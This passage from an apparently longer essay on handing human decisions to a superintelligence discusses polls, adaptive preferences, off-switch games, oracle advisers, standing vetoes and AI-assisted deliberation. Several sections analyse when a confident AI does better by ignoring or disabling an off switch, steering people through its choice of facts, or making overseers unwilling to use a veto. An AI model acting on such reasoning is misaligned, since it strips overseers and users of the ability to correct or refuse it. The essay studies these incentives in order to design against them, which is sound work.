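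Another limit is that people can give away only their own choices. Nadia can hand over her choice of flat, but not her sister's. A generation that permanently handed over the government of human affairs would also be giving away the say of everyone born later, who could not have agreed to it.

### Would people choose to delegate?

IE University in Spain surveyed 2,500 adults in seven European countries, and a quarter said they would prefer AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians (World Economic Forum, *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*, 2019).

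The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public opinion on AI, has asked a similar question around the world. Its *A global snapshot of trust and AI* covers three survey rounds between March and August 2025, with about 1,000 people in each. *How the World Lives with AI*, the project's review of a year of such surveys, reports that 37 per cent of people expected AI to decide better for them than their governments do, although 58 per cent trusted chatbots more than elected representatives. The project's summary overstates the first result by giving the impression that people everywhere agreed.

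In a later round, 1,103 people in 69 countries were also asked who should decide. Some of the results follow, with the questions as the Collective Intelligence Project paraphrases them.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Could AI make better decisions on your behalf than elected representatives? | 36.6% agreed |
| How would you most like community decisions handled? | 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, 8.4% wanted a human to decide for them, and 49.7% wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided |
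| Even if AI decides more accurately than humans, may it set a criminal sentence? | 70.6% said never |
| Even if AI decides more accurately than humans, may it decide the rules everyone lives under? | 65.8% said never |

The last two questions are close to the concession at the start of the refusal, because respondents had to assume that the machine judges better. About two thirds still said it should never make the rules. In every demographic group, at least 45 per cent agreed that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected. That reason rests on people's right to decide, so AI could not remove it by becoming more accurate. While 36.6 per cent thought AI could decide better, only 3.7 per cent wanted it to decide for them, which also suggests that accuracy is not the only issue, although the two questions were about different kinds of decision.

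These figures are rough because the project recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 67 per cent of them were under 35. The project says the survey is not a nationally representative poll. People also seem less firm about small matters. A third would rather have an AI quickly apply existing rules than have a longer meeting in person. Drawing on other answers, the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* concludes that people may accept AI agents "under recoverable conditions", in which human judgement and a means of redress remain.

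Government use of AI is a separate matter, but the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* reports that most people remain sceptical about that too. The OECD's 2025 survey asked how likely government agencies using AI were to achieve things such as lower costs, better-tailored services and the protection of personal information.

Most people asked in opinion polls so far have not agreed to a handover, though polls can't show who has a right to decide. Both sides should worry that in the Collective Intelligence Project's later round, 48.7 per cent said one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would change nothing. People who feel that way might hand their say to a machine without minding much, and it isn't obvious that this should count as a free choice.

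### Wants that people adjust to what they can get

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. People also stop wanting what they can't have, often without noticing, and philosophers call the wants that result *adaptive preferences*. Amartya Sen thought this made satisfaction a poor measure of how well people live. He cited a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers rated their health as poor or indifferent. Only about one widow in forty did, though widows were among the most deprived people in the region.

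The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for most of her life. Men at the kiln could move up to better-paid work but women couldn't, and Jayamma didn't complain because she thought that was the way things were. An AI that gave Jayamma what she wanted would have left her carrying bricks. Nussbaum proposes judging people's lives partly by a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, such as having good health and taking part in politics.

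This can count against the refusal. Everyone now alive has had to live with ageing, death and unreliable governments. When people say that death gives life its meaning, or that it is better to make one's own mistakes, they may be like the fox, belittling what they cannot have. A superintelligence could make the alternatives available for the first time, and the wish to refuse its help might then not last long.

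But the same suspicion applies to the wish to delegate. Someone who has never had any influence over her town may tell a pollster that she would be happy for a machine to run it. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) starts from the thought that consent is extremely important but often suspicious, and tries to explain both through the value of autonomy. For someone who starts there, suspicious consent is a reason for more care, but it doesn't give anyone else the right to answer for the person who gave it.

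Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns against treating deprived people as though they couldn't make their own choices. A woman who eats last and least may be making a sensible bargain if her husband's family is her only protection. Khader still thinks outsiders can judge a preference to be bad for the person who has it. She wants them to check that judgement with the person and work with her to improve her situation, not to override her.

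An AI could follow this advice better than most aid workers. It could make sure Jayamma was offered better-paid work, then leave her to accept or decline it. If she still preferred carrying bricks once she had a real alternative, it would be much harder to call her preference adaptive. Adaptive preferences are therefore a good reason to widen people's options before asking what they want, but a much weaker reason to stop asking.

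### What refusing costs

About 60 million people die every year, many from causes a superintelligence might be able to prevent. Anyone who argues for refusing has to say how many of these deaths it would allow.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans whose whole purpose is to do what ants want, and a fungus that is killing the ants. In one version, the humans may only give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food is, but they can't explain infectious disease. In another, the humans may act, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal, which ants couldn't understand. The colonies collapse in both versions. If a superintelligence were as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, allowing it to do only what people understand could deprive them of most of its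 help.

Conitzer sees problems with guessing, too. In a further version, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand, much as CEV would. It decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop quickly. The council's members disagree about this, and Conitzer doubts that such questions have a meaningful answer.

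The comparison probably overstates what people would lose by refusing, because they can agree to things whose workings they don't understand. A patient may not know how an anaesthetic works, but she knows what it is for, can ask how other patients got on, and can say no. Unlike the ants, people could accept an antifungal on those terms. An AI that invented a malaria vaccine could offer it to everyone, and the refusal would not stop anyone from taking it. People would lose only the benefits that require the AI to act without their agreement.

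Those benefits would include saved lives, since some people would turn down the vaccine and die. In Nadia's town, the council might still be arguing about the wall when the river rose. If an AI could have moved the 200 households but didn't because nobody had authorised it, some people would have drowned so that the town could decide for itself. Feinberg would let an adult knowingly risk her life if she endangered nobody else, but the flood would also drown people who had been asking the council to act for years.

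A neighbour who wants the AI to take over might complain that Nadia's refusal also makes a choice for him. The complaint doesn't apply to his own affairs, since he can let the AI run his diet, savings and love life if he likes. But the AI must decide about the flood wall for both of them or for neither, so one of them will have to live under an arrangement they rejected. The neighbour can try again next year if the town refuses, though, while Nadia may never get another chance if it accepts a system that nobody can switch off.

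### Is it only status quo bias?

People tend to prefer whatever they already have. In a 1980s experiment, researchers gave one group of students a mug and another a bar of chocolate, then offered each group a swap. About nine in ten kept what they had been given, while students who could choose freely split almost evenly. People's attachment to human decision-making might be a similar bias, since they have never known anything else.

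In "The Reversal Test" (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad, and that reducing it would be bad too, is claiming that the present amount happens to be about right. She should explain why. If she doesn't, others may suspect her of the bias. They had in mind people who oppose raising human intelligence but would not want to lower it.

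Many people who would hate to see a larger share of decisions left to machines would also hate to see a smaller one, because they would have to give up automatic brakes, spam filters and pacemakers. It would be a strange coincidence if the share were exactly right at the time they were asked.

Bostrom and Ord add another test, which we can apply to the town. Suppose an AI has run its flood defences for fifty years and nobody has drowned. If Nadia would oppose switching the AI off and returning the decisions to the council, she needs to explain why she would also have opposed switching it on.

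One explanation is that one mistake is easier to correct than the other. People who keep too many decisions can hand some over later, but people who permanently hand over too many can't take any back. Suppose, for illustration, that a handover has a 90 per cent chance of a good outcome, worth 10, and a 10 per cent chance of a bad one. If the handover is permanent, the bad outcome is worth −200, and the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200, or −11. If people can end it within a year, the bad outcome is worth only −5, and the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5, or 8.5. Someone who rejects the permanent handover but accepts the temporary one is not biased towards the status quo, because she favours a change.

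Waiting can also do irreversible harm, because anyone who dies while the town is still holding its annual trials can't benefit from what it learns. In the example, a permanent handover could be justified only if a year's delay did more harm than the 19.5-point difference between the two arrangements, and if people had no way to start with a temporary handover.

A bigger difficulty is that the calculation depends on the chance of delegation going badly, while the argument for refusing started from the premise that the AI is right about what people would choose. If that chance is zero, both arrangements are worth 10, and the option to withdraw adds nothing. The appeal to irreversibility therefore relies on the possibility of error. It is a very good reason to refuse while nobody can show that the chance is small, but it can't explain why a faultless AI should leave the decision with people.

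If Nadia refuses as a matter of right, she can explain her refusal without claiming that the present share of automated decisions is ideal. She thinks that people who have to live under a decision should be able to take it back. Her spam filter easily meets that standard, and so does the AI that runs the flood defences if the town can switch it off. Many existing arrangements do much worse, including some run entirely by humans. In the Collective Intelligence Project's later round, 45.8 per cent felt that their opinion mattered only a little, or not at all, in the place where it mattered most to them. Nadia's principle gives her a reason to object to that, which mere attachment to the way things are would not.

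## Ways to use a superintelligence while people keep the decision

If a town wants to be able to switch off its flood-control AI, it needs one that won't resist. This is hard to arrange because an AI with orders to prevent floods can't do so without power, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. Any arrangement that leaves decisions with people has to address this problem and specify what the AI would still determine and who could refuse it.

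### An AI that is unsure what people want

Stuart Russell proposes leaving the machine uncertain about its goal. Researchers model this as an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine both score according to how well the person's wants are satisfied, but only the person knows what those wants are. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine in this position would not disable its off switch.

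Suppose an AI is considering whether to sign Nadia up for the courtyard flat. It can sign at once, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off. Let u be the value to her of having the AI sign, counting it as 0 if nothing happens. If the AI signs at once, it expects E[u], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. If it waits, and Nadia never makes a mistake, she will allow the plan when u is positive and stop it when u is negative. The result is max(u, 0), the larger of u and 0. So:

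E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

The left side is the AI's expected value from waiting, and the right side is the highest expected value it can get by deciding alone. The inequality holds because max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, so its average can't be less than the average of either.

Suppose the AI thinks the flat has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to Nadia and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Signing at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2, on average. Waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6, because she stops the plan if it is bad. An AI that cares only about her wants therefore gains 4 points by leaving her the switch.

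If the AI studies Nadia until it is 99 per cent sure she would like the flat, signing yields 9.8 and waiting yields 9.9, so waiting is still slightly better. But if Nadia wrongly stops one good plan in ten and wrongly allows one bad plan in ten, waiting yields 0.99 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.1 × 10, or about 8.9, and the AI does better to sign without asking.

| How sure the AI is that she would like the flat | Sign at once | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs 10% of the time |
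|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

If p is the AI's confidence and e is Nadia's error rate, signing yields 10(2p − 1) and waiting yields 10(p − e). Waiting is better only while p is less than 1 − e, which for Nadia is 90 per cent. With these payoffs, the AI defers only while its confidence about what she wants is lower than her own reliability. The refusal assumes that a superintelligence predicts Nadia's reflective choices better than she does, and at that point this kind of AI no longer defers. It therefore defers while the refusal from error has force, but not once the refusal from right is the only argument left.

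Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think an AI should sometimes stop deferring. For example, they say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child a big red off switch. This wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, they add, because the toddler's problem is limited reasoning. Most people would agree about both passengers. But their calculation of when an AI should defer only compares the AI's confidence with the person's reliability. It sets no minimum level of competence above which an adult keeps the switch however good the machine becomes. Feinberg's account of competence includes such a minimum, and designers would have to add one here.

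They could also try to keep the AI permanently unsure. The same paper shows what this costs. For an AI with bell-curve beliefs about u, the incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here μ is the AI's best guess at u, σ² is the variance of its belief, and π′ is how much more likely the person becomes to allow a plan as it gets better for her. P(correction) is the chance that she overrules the AI's best guess. Raising σ² strengthens the incentive and makes the AI easier to correct, but an AI that is less sure than its evidence warrants gives worse help, and the loss grows with the number of options it has to choose from.

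The model also assumes that the AI can learn about u only by watching what the person does with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. A superintelligence with a detailed model of Nadia would have many other sources.

### Deference that fails earlier

The AI may stop deferring well before it is 90 per cent sure. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons: the AI might not value learning in the way the inequality requires, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. For example, Nadia might approve the AI's plan because somebody was waiting for an answer, which is why she signed the river lease. An AI that expected this would have less reason to ask.

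The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the AI knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption. In their example, someone wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

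| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she will say no to version 1.0, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and yes to version 2.0. The average result is 1. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4, or 1.75. So an AI that shares her goals exactly does better by sometimes acting without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational.

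If the person and the AI could talk, they could avoid this. Garber and colleagues prove that when either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely take the whole decision. Nadia could probably tell a superintelligence everything she had noticed about three flats, but it could not tell her everything it had noticed about the housing market, the river and her own habits. By this result, the decision goes to the AI, because only the AI can hold all the information. Giving the person more information, or the AI less, can also backfire by making the AI defer less often.

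Engineers can reduce the failures that happen when an AI misunderstands people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building with blocks. The robot doesn't know which of two shapes the person wants. Two blocks are already stacked. An L needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order, while for the other shape the next block must go at the side.

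Suppose she wants the other shape, but the robot starts out 75 per cent sure that she wants the L. She puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes she is just building, and not trying to tell it anything, calculates that someone making an L would do this half the time. Its confidence in the L falls only to 60 per cent, so it puts the last block on top and finishes the wrong shape. If she had put her block on top, it would have added one at the side and still finished the L. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the L, she has no move that will stop it from finishing the L.

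A robot that treats her moves as messages does better. It reasons that if she wanted the L, she would have put the block on top, where nobody could misunderstand it, so a block at the side must mean she wants the other shape. She can then correct the robot whatever it believed at the start, so this approach doesn't depend on keeping the robot ignorant. But a superintelligence may understand her message perfectly and still consider it a mistake, as Fred's friend does when Fred asks for box A.

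*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to the whole approach because, if some values are incommensurable, as Isaiah Berlin believed, the "true utility function" that the AI in an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. Nadia's choice between novels and contracts may involve such values. The objection usually counts against assistance games, but for choices like hers it also gives the AI a reason to wait that remains however much it learns about her.

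Designers could instead give a person's "no" a value of its own. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the command to shut down as an emergency stop, whose value does not depend on the task the AI is doing. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can add up to another. If obeying the stop ranked above every task in this way, the AI would stop even if it were 99 per cent confident about the flat. It would also obey some foolish orders to stop, which people who hold the refusal would accept. They would still have to decide whose order counts when Nadia and her neighbour shout different things.

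### An AI that only advises

A simpler idea is to let the AI answer questions but give it no power to act. Nick Bostrom calls such a system an *oracle*. Nadia asks it about the three flats, it tells her about the floods and the bar, and she signs whichever lease she likes. This is fully compatible with the refusal, and it gives her most of the benefit, because she had chosen badly mainly because she lacked information.

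Advice can still determine which job Nadia takes. Suppose there are 20 true and relevant facts about the publisher and the law firm, and she has the patience to hear five. The AI could give her 15,504 different accurate briefings. If it knows which ones would lead her to choose the publisher, it chooses her job when it chooses a briefing. It has to leave out 15 facts and may not intend to steer her, but it can foresee the effect of each selection, so it can't influence her unknowingly. Telling her all 20 facts would not help, because she would stop listening.

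Some restrictions would reduce this power. The AI could choose facts by a rule that ignores which option she would pick, such as starting with whatever would surprise her most. It could also make the best case for each job. In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges, in the hope that each would expose the other's lies. That seems promising for questions like how often the river floods. It is less helpful with novels and contracts, because both systems could tell the truth and the more skilful one could still win.

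An adviser also has to decide when to speak. If Teresa asked it whether God exists, it should tell her what it knows. If it raised the subject in the week before her vows because it had calculated that doing so would lead her to leave the convent, it would be managing her, even if it used the same words. The difference is its reason for speaking, which Teresa can't observe, so somebody would have to inspect how the system selects what to say.

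Refusing to recommend anything is not neutral either. If Nadia has heard the facts and asks which job the AI would pick for her, a refusal treats her as too weak to hear an opinion. It would be more respectful to answer, give reasons she can check, and say which of them depend on how much she cares about money. If she follows the advice every time, her decision adds little to the outcome, but she can still refuse when the advice seems wrong to her, and nobody has to predict when that will be.

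Advice alone is much less adequate for the town. A flood AI that may only give advice can't close a sluice gate while the council is asleep. If people want it to act in such cases, they have to authorise it beforehand and set rules about what it may do.

### A few rules that people can learn

Yudkowsky sketched a pleasant future in which the world has a few background rules that people can learn, and nobody manages their lives in detail. People would experience these rules as the way nature behaves, not as laws that someone enforces. One existing rule, which he would like to see replaced, is that people age, weaken, lose neurons and die. He wants the rules to be plain enough that people can predict and manipulate their world, and he thinks this would make the future easier to understand than any modern legal system.

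He gave a fuller argument in "Free to Optimize", a 2009 post on LessWrong. It begins with courts that follow precedent. A judge who decided each case afresh might sometimes reach a better result, but nobody could sign a contract and know what it would mean. On this view, the law provides a predictable setting in which people can improve their own lives, and it doesn't have to make the world perfect. A superintelligence that adjusted every detail for the best would be like a court with no precedents. It would rearrange the consequences of whatever Nadia did, so her own planning would matter very little.

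Limiting a superintelligence to publicly known rules is an attractive answer to the fear that it would manage people's lives. If the AI guaranteed a month's warning of every flood, for example, residents could decide whether to build a wall, move the graves, or carry the furniture upstairs and hold a festival. They would know what the AI does and would not have to wonder whether it had arranged a quarrel among them over the chapel.

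Choosing the rules is still a bigger decision than any the rules leave to people. A rule against ageing would change marriage, inheritance, careers and the number of children the world has room for. A superintelligence might also foresee what everyone would do under each set of rules. If it chose a month's warning rather than a week's because it wanted the town to keep its chapel, it would be steering the residents just as much as if it had moved the stones itself, even if it never interfered again. So the proposal protects people from an AI that keeps interfering, but not from the initial choice of rules, unless they make that choice themselves or can reverse it.

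Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), people would not make the decision themselves. Yudkowsky regards any rules the programmers might add as guesses, so he leaves the choice to people's extrapolated volitions. People would get no vote on the rules they had to live by, though they might find those rules very easy to understand.

### One judge and one bit

The *Last Judge* who might inspect a CEV's predicted outcome could only approve or stop it. Yudkowsky suggests choosing someone tolerant and broad-minded. Limiting the judge to a single yes-or-no answer is a safeguard, because he can't add his own wishes to the plan. This safeguard would weaken if the AI could return with a new plan after every refusal. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one possibility out of about a million, so a judge who could keep refusing would gradually gain control over the outcome.

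A single yes-or-no verdict is a crude way to judge a civilisation. Yudkowsky imagines a judge who sees parents weeping because the system has set their infants on a course away from ordinary humanity, and who then reads the sage moral philosophy that justifies it. The judge can't reject that part of the plan and keep the rest, so sparing the parents this grief would also mean refusing the cures for disease. Yudkowsky does not claim that he would answer ten such questions correctly.

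The judge would also have to understand what he saw. A summary short enough to read in a lifetime would leave out nearly everything, and the AI would probably have to write it. Yudkowsky thinks a Last Judge would be hard to set up safely and is not sure that the finished theory would call for one. He might do without one if the system proved better than its programmers at checking itself. That would be reasonable to someone who refuses to let the AI decide only because it may be wrong. But anyone who believes people have a right to make the decision would still want a person to approve the plan, even if the machine had checked it perfectly, and would also object to the programmers choosing that person.

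### What a standing veto costs the AI

People might keep a permanent veto, since a single inspection at the start would not let them change their minds later. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers how an AI would treat such a veto if it regarded its goal as settled and thought that human interventions corrected nothing. Nearly any goal that takes time is less likely to be achieved if somebody can cancel the work halfway, so the AI would benefit if people became less inclined to use the veto.

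Clark argues that giving an AI the goal of promoting human welfare solves only half of this problem. If the goal were correctly specified, the AI would have a reason not to destroy people, because that would defeat its purpose. But without hurting anyone much, it could become indispensable or influence the few people who hold the veto, so that they could still stop it but would never want to. Suppose a hundred overseers can stop an AI that serves eight billion people. If its goal simply adds up everyone's welfare, the overseers account for about one part in 80 million of the total, so their loss of independence would barely change that total.

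Clark describes ways to avoid this. Designers could make people's autonomy a constraint that the AI may not break, so that it can't trade a small loss of autonomy for a large gain in something else. They could also adopt an account of welfare on which everyone is worse off under a power that answers to nobody, which is close to Pettit's complaint about domination. The harm would then count for all eight billion people, not just the few overseers. An AI that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would also have its own reason to keep them independent.

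That last way out is the most natural one for the systems people can build now, which make plenty of mistakes, but it doesn't work against the AI assumed in the refusal, which is already right about what people want. Clark points out that the argument has limits. Researchers dispute whether AI systems hold goals in this settled way, having an incentive to do something doesn't mean an AI will do it, and an AI whose overseers hardly ever intervene would gain little by managing them. But the argument gives the town a practical reason not to leave the switch with three engineers. Spreading the veto among the residents would make it harder to capture and would give it to the people who have to live by the river.

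### Machines that draft and people who vote

Forty thousand residents can't discuss a flood wall in one room. The political scientist James Fishkin has long argued that democracies find it hard to combine equal influence, mass participation and real deliberation. An AI could help by running thousands of small discussions at once and finding where people agree.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system of this kind on more than 5,000 people in Britain. They named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people could reach agreement by arguing under fair conditions. Members of a small group first wrote down their opinions on a public question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might share, and another model predicted how each member would rank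 them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election, then showed the members the winning draft. They criticised it, the system revised it, and they voted on the results.

Group members preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, and people who exchanged opinions without a mediator did not converge in this way. The revised statements took account of minority criticisms. The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a sample chosen to represent the population.

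These effects are modest. A 56 per cent preference means that people still preferred the human mediators' statements nearly half the time. The Habermas Machine did not check facts, so a statement could win agreement and still be false, which would matter a great deal if a group agreed on a wall that was a metre too low. A town also doesn't always need agreement, since the 200 households by the water may have good reason to keep disagreeing with everyone else.

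The design contains a small version of CEV. It infers people's preferences, predicts how they would rank options they haven't seen, and combines the predictions. But it uses the result only to choose which draft to show them. If a prediction is wrong, they say so, and their criticism replaces it. Rousseau's lawgiver likewise could draft laws but not enact them.

Fish and colleagues (2023) used a related method in *Generative Social Choice*. They surveyed people about how far chatbots should adapt to individual users, and had a language model produce five statements intended to represent the range of opinion. Of 100 participants, 93 felt mostly or perfectly represented by the set. Five statements can preserve a disagreement that a single one would hide, so this method may suit the flood wall better. It relies on the model to predict how much people would endorse statements they had never read.

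Voting makes the result the residents' own, as it does for the jury whose verdict the clerk predicted. But people will be tempted to drop the vote as these predictions improve. If the system is right 99 times in 100 about how the residents will vote, holding the vote will look like an expensive formality. A superintelligence could also steer the result by controlling the drafts, as the adviser could by choosing among its briefings. The residents would be safer if they could write rival drafts, use systems from different makers, and vote for none of the above.

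### The rules developers write today

Two chatbot makers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have already written down how their models should treat users' decisions. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to respect people's autonomy and "their right to make decisions within their own purview". If someone chooses a legal activity that is dangerous only to himself, Claude may express concern but should generally leave the choice with him. This is very close to Feinberg's position. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own".

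Rules of this kind help with the failure in the assistance game. In its document, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and says that this priority should not depend on Claude doubting its own judgement. An AI that followed the rule would leave the switch alone whether it was 60 or 99 per cent confident. Anthropic's reason is that people can't yet verify whether an AI's values and judgement are good, and it expects to give its models more independence as trust grows. This reason is therefore a refusal from error, even though the rule doesn't refer to the model's own uncertainty.

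OpenAI's rule covers less than it seems to. Users who let a chatbot make their moral judgements, as some did in Sharma and colleagues' study, can lose practice in deciding even if the chatbot has no agenda. A written rule is also only a target for training, so a company can publish an excellent one and still find that its model usually, but not always, follows it.

Nadia can say no to a chatbot about her own flat, but she has no say over the document that sets out when it should defer to her. The companies write these rules and can change them. That may be good enough for a product she can stop using. It would be weak protection under a superintelligence, because the people it governed would keep their decisions only as long as the company, or whoever came to control the company, wanted them to.

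### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What the AI still determines | Who can say no | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | Its estimate of what a person wants, and whether to ask her | The person, while the AI is unsure | The AI becomes more confident than she is reliable |
| Advice only | Which facts she hears, and in what order | The person who asked | The choice of facts can settle her decision, and some emergencies need action |
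| Background rules | The conditions under which everyone lives, unless people choose the rules | Nobody, unless the rules can be repealed | An AI that foresees the effects of each rule can steer people by choosing among them |
| Last Judge | The whole plan, and probably the summary of it | One person, once | One bit can't separate the good parts from the bad, and everyone else is bound by it |
| Standing veto | Everything that nobody stops | Whoever holds the veto | The AI may gain by making sure that nobody wants to use it |
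| AI-assisted deliberation | Which drafts people see | The voters | Control of the drafts can shape the vote, and accurate predictions tempt people to skip it |
| Developers' written rules | How to apply the rules in each conversation | Users in their own affairs, and the company on everything else | The company can change the rules, and the model may not follow them |
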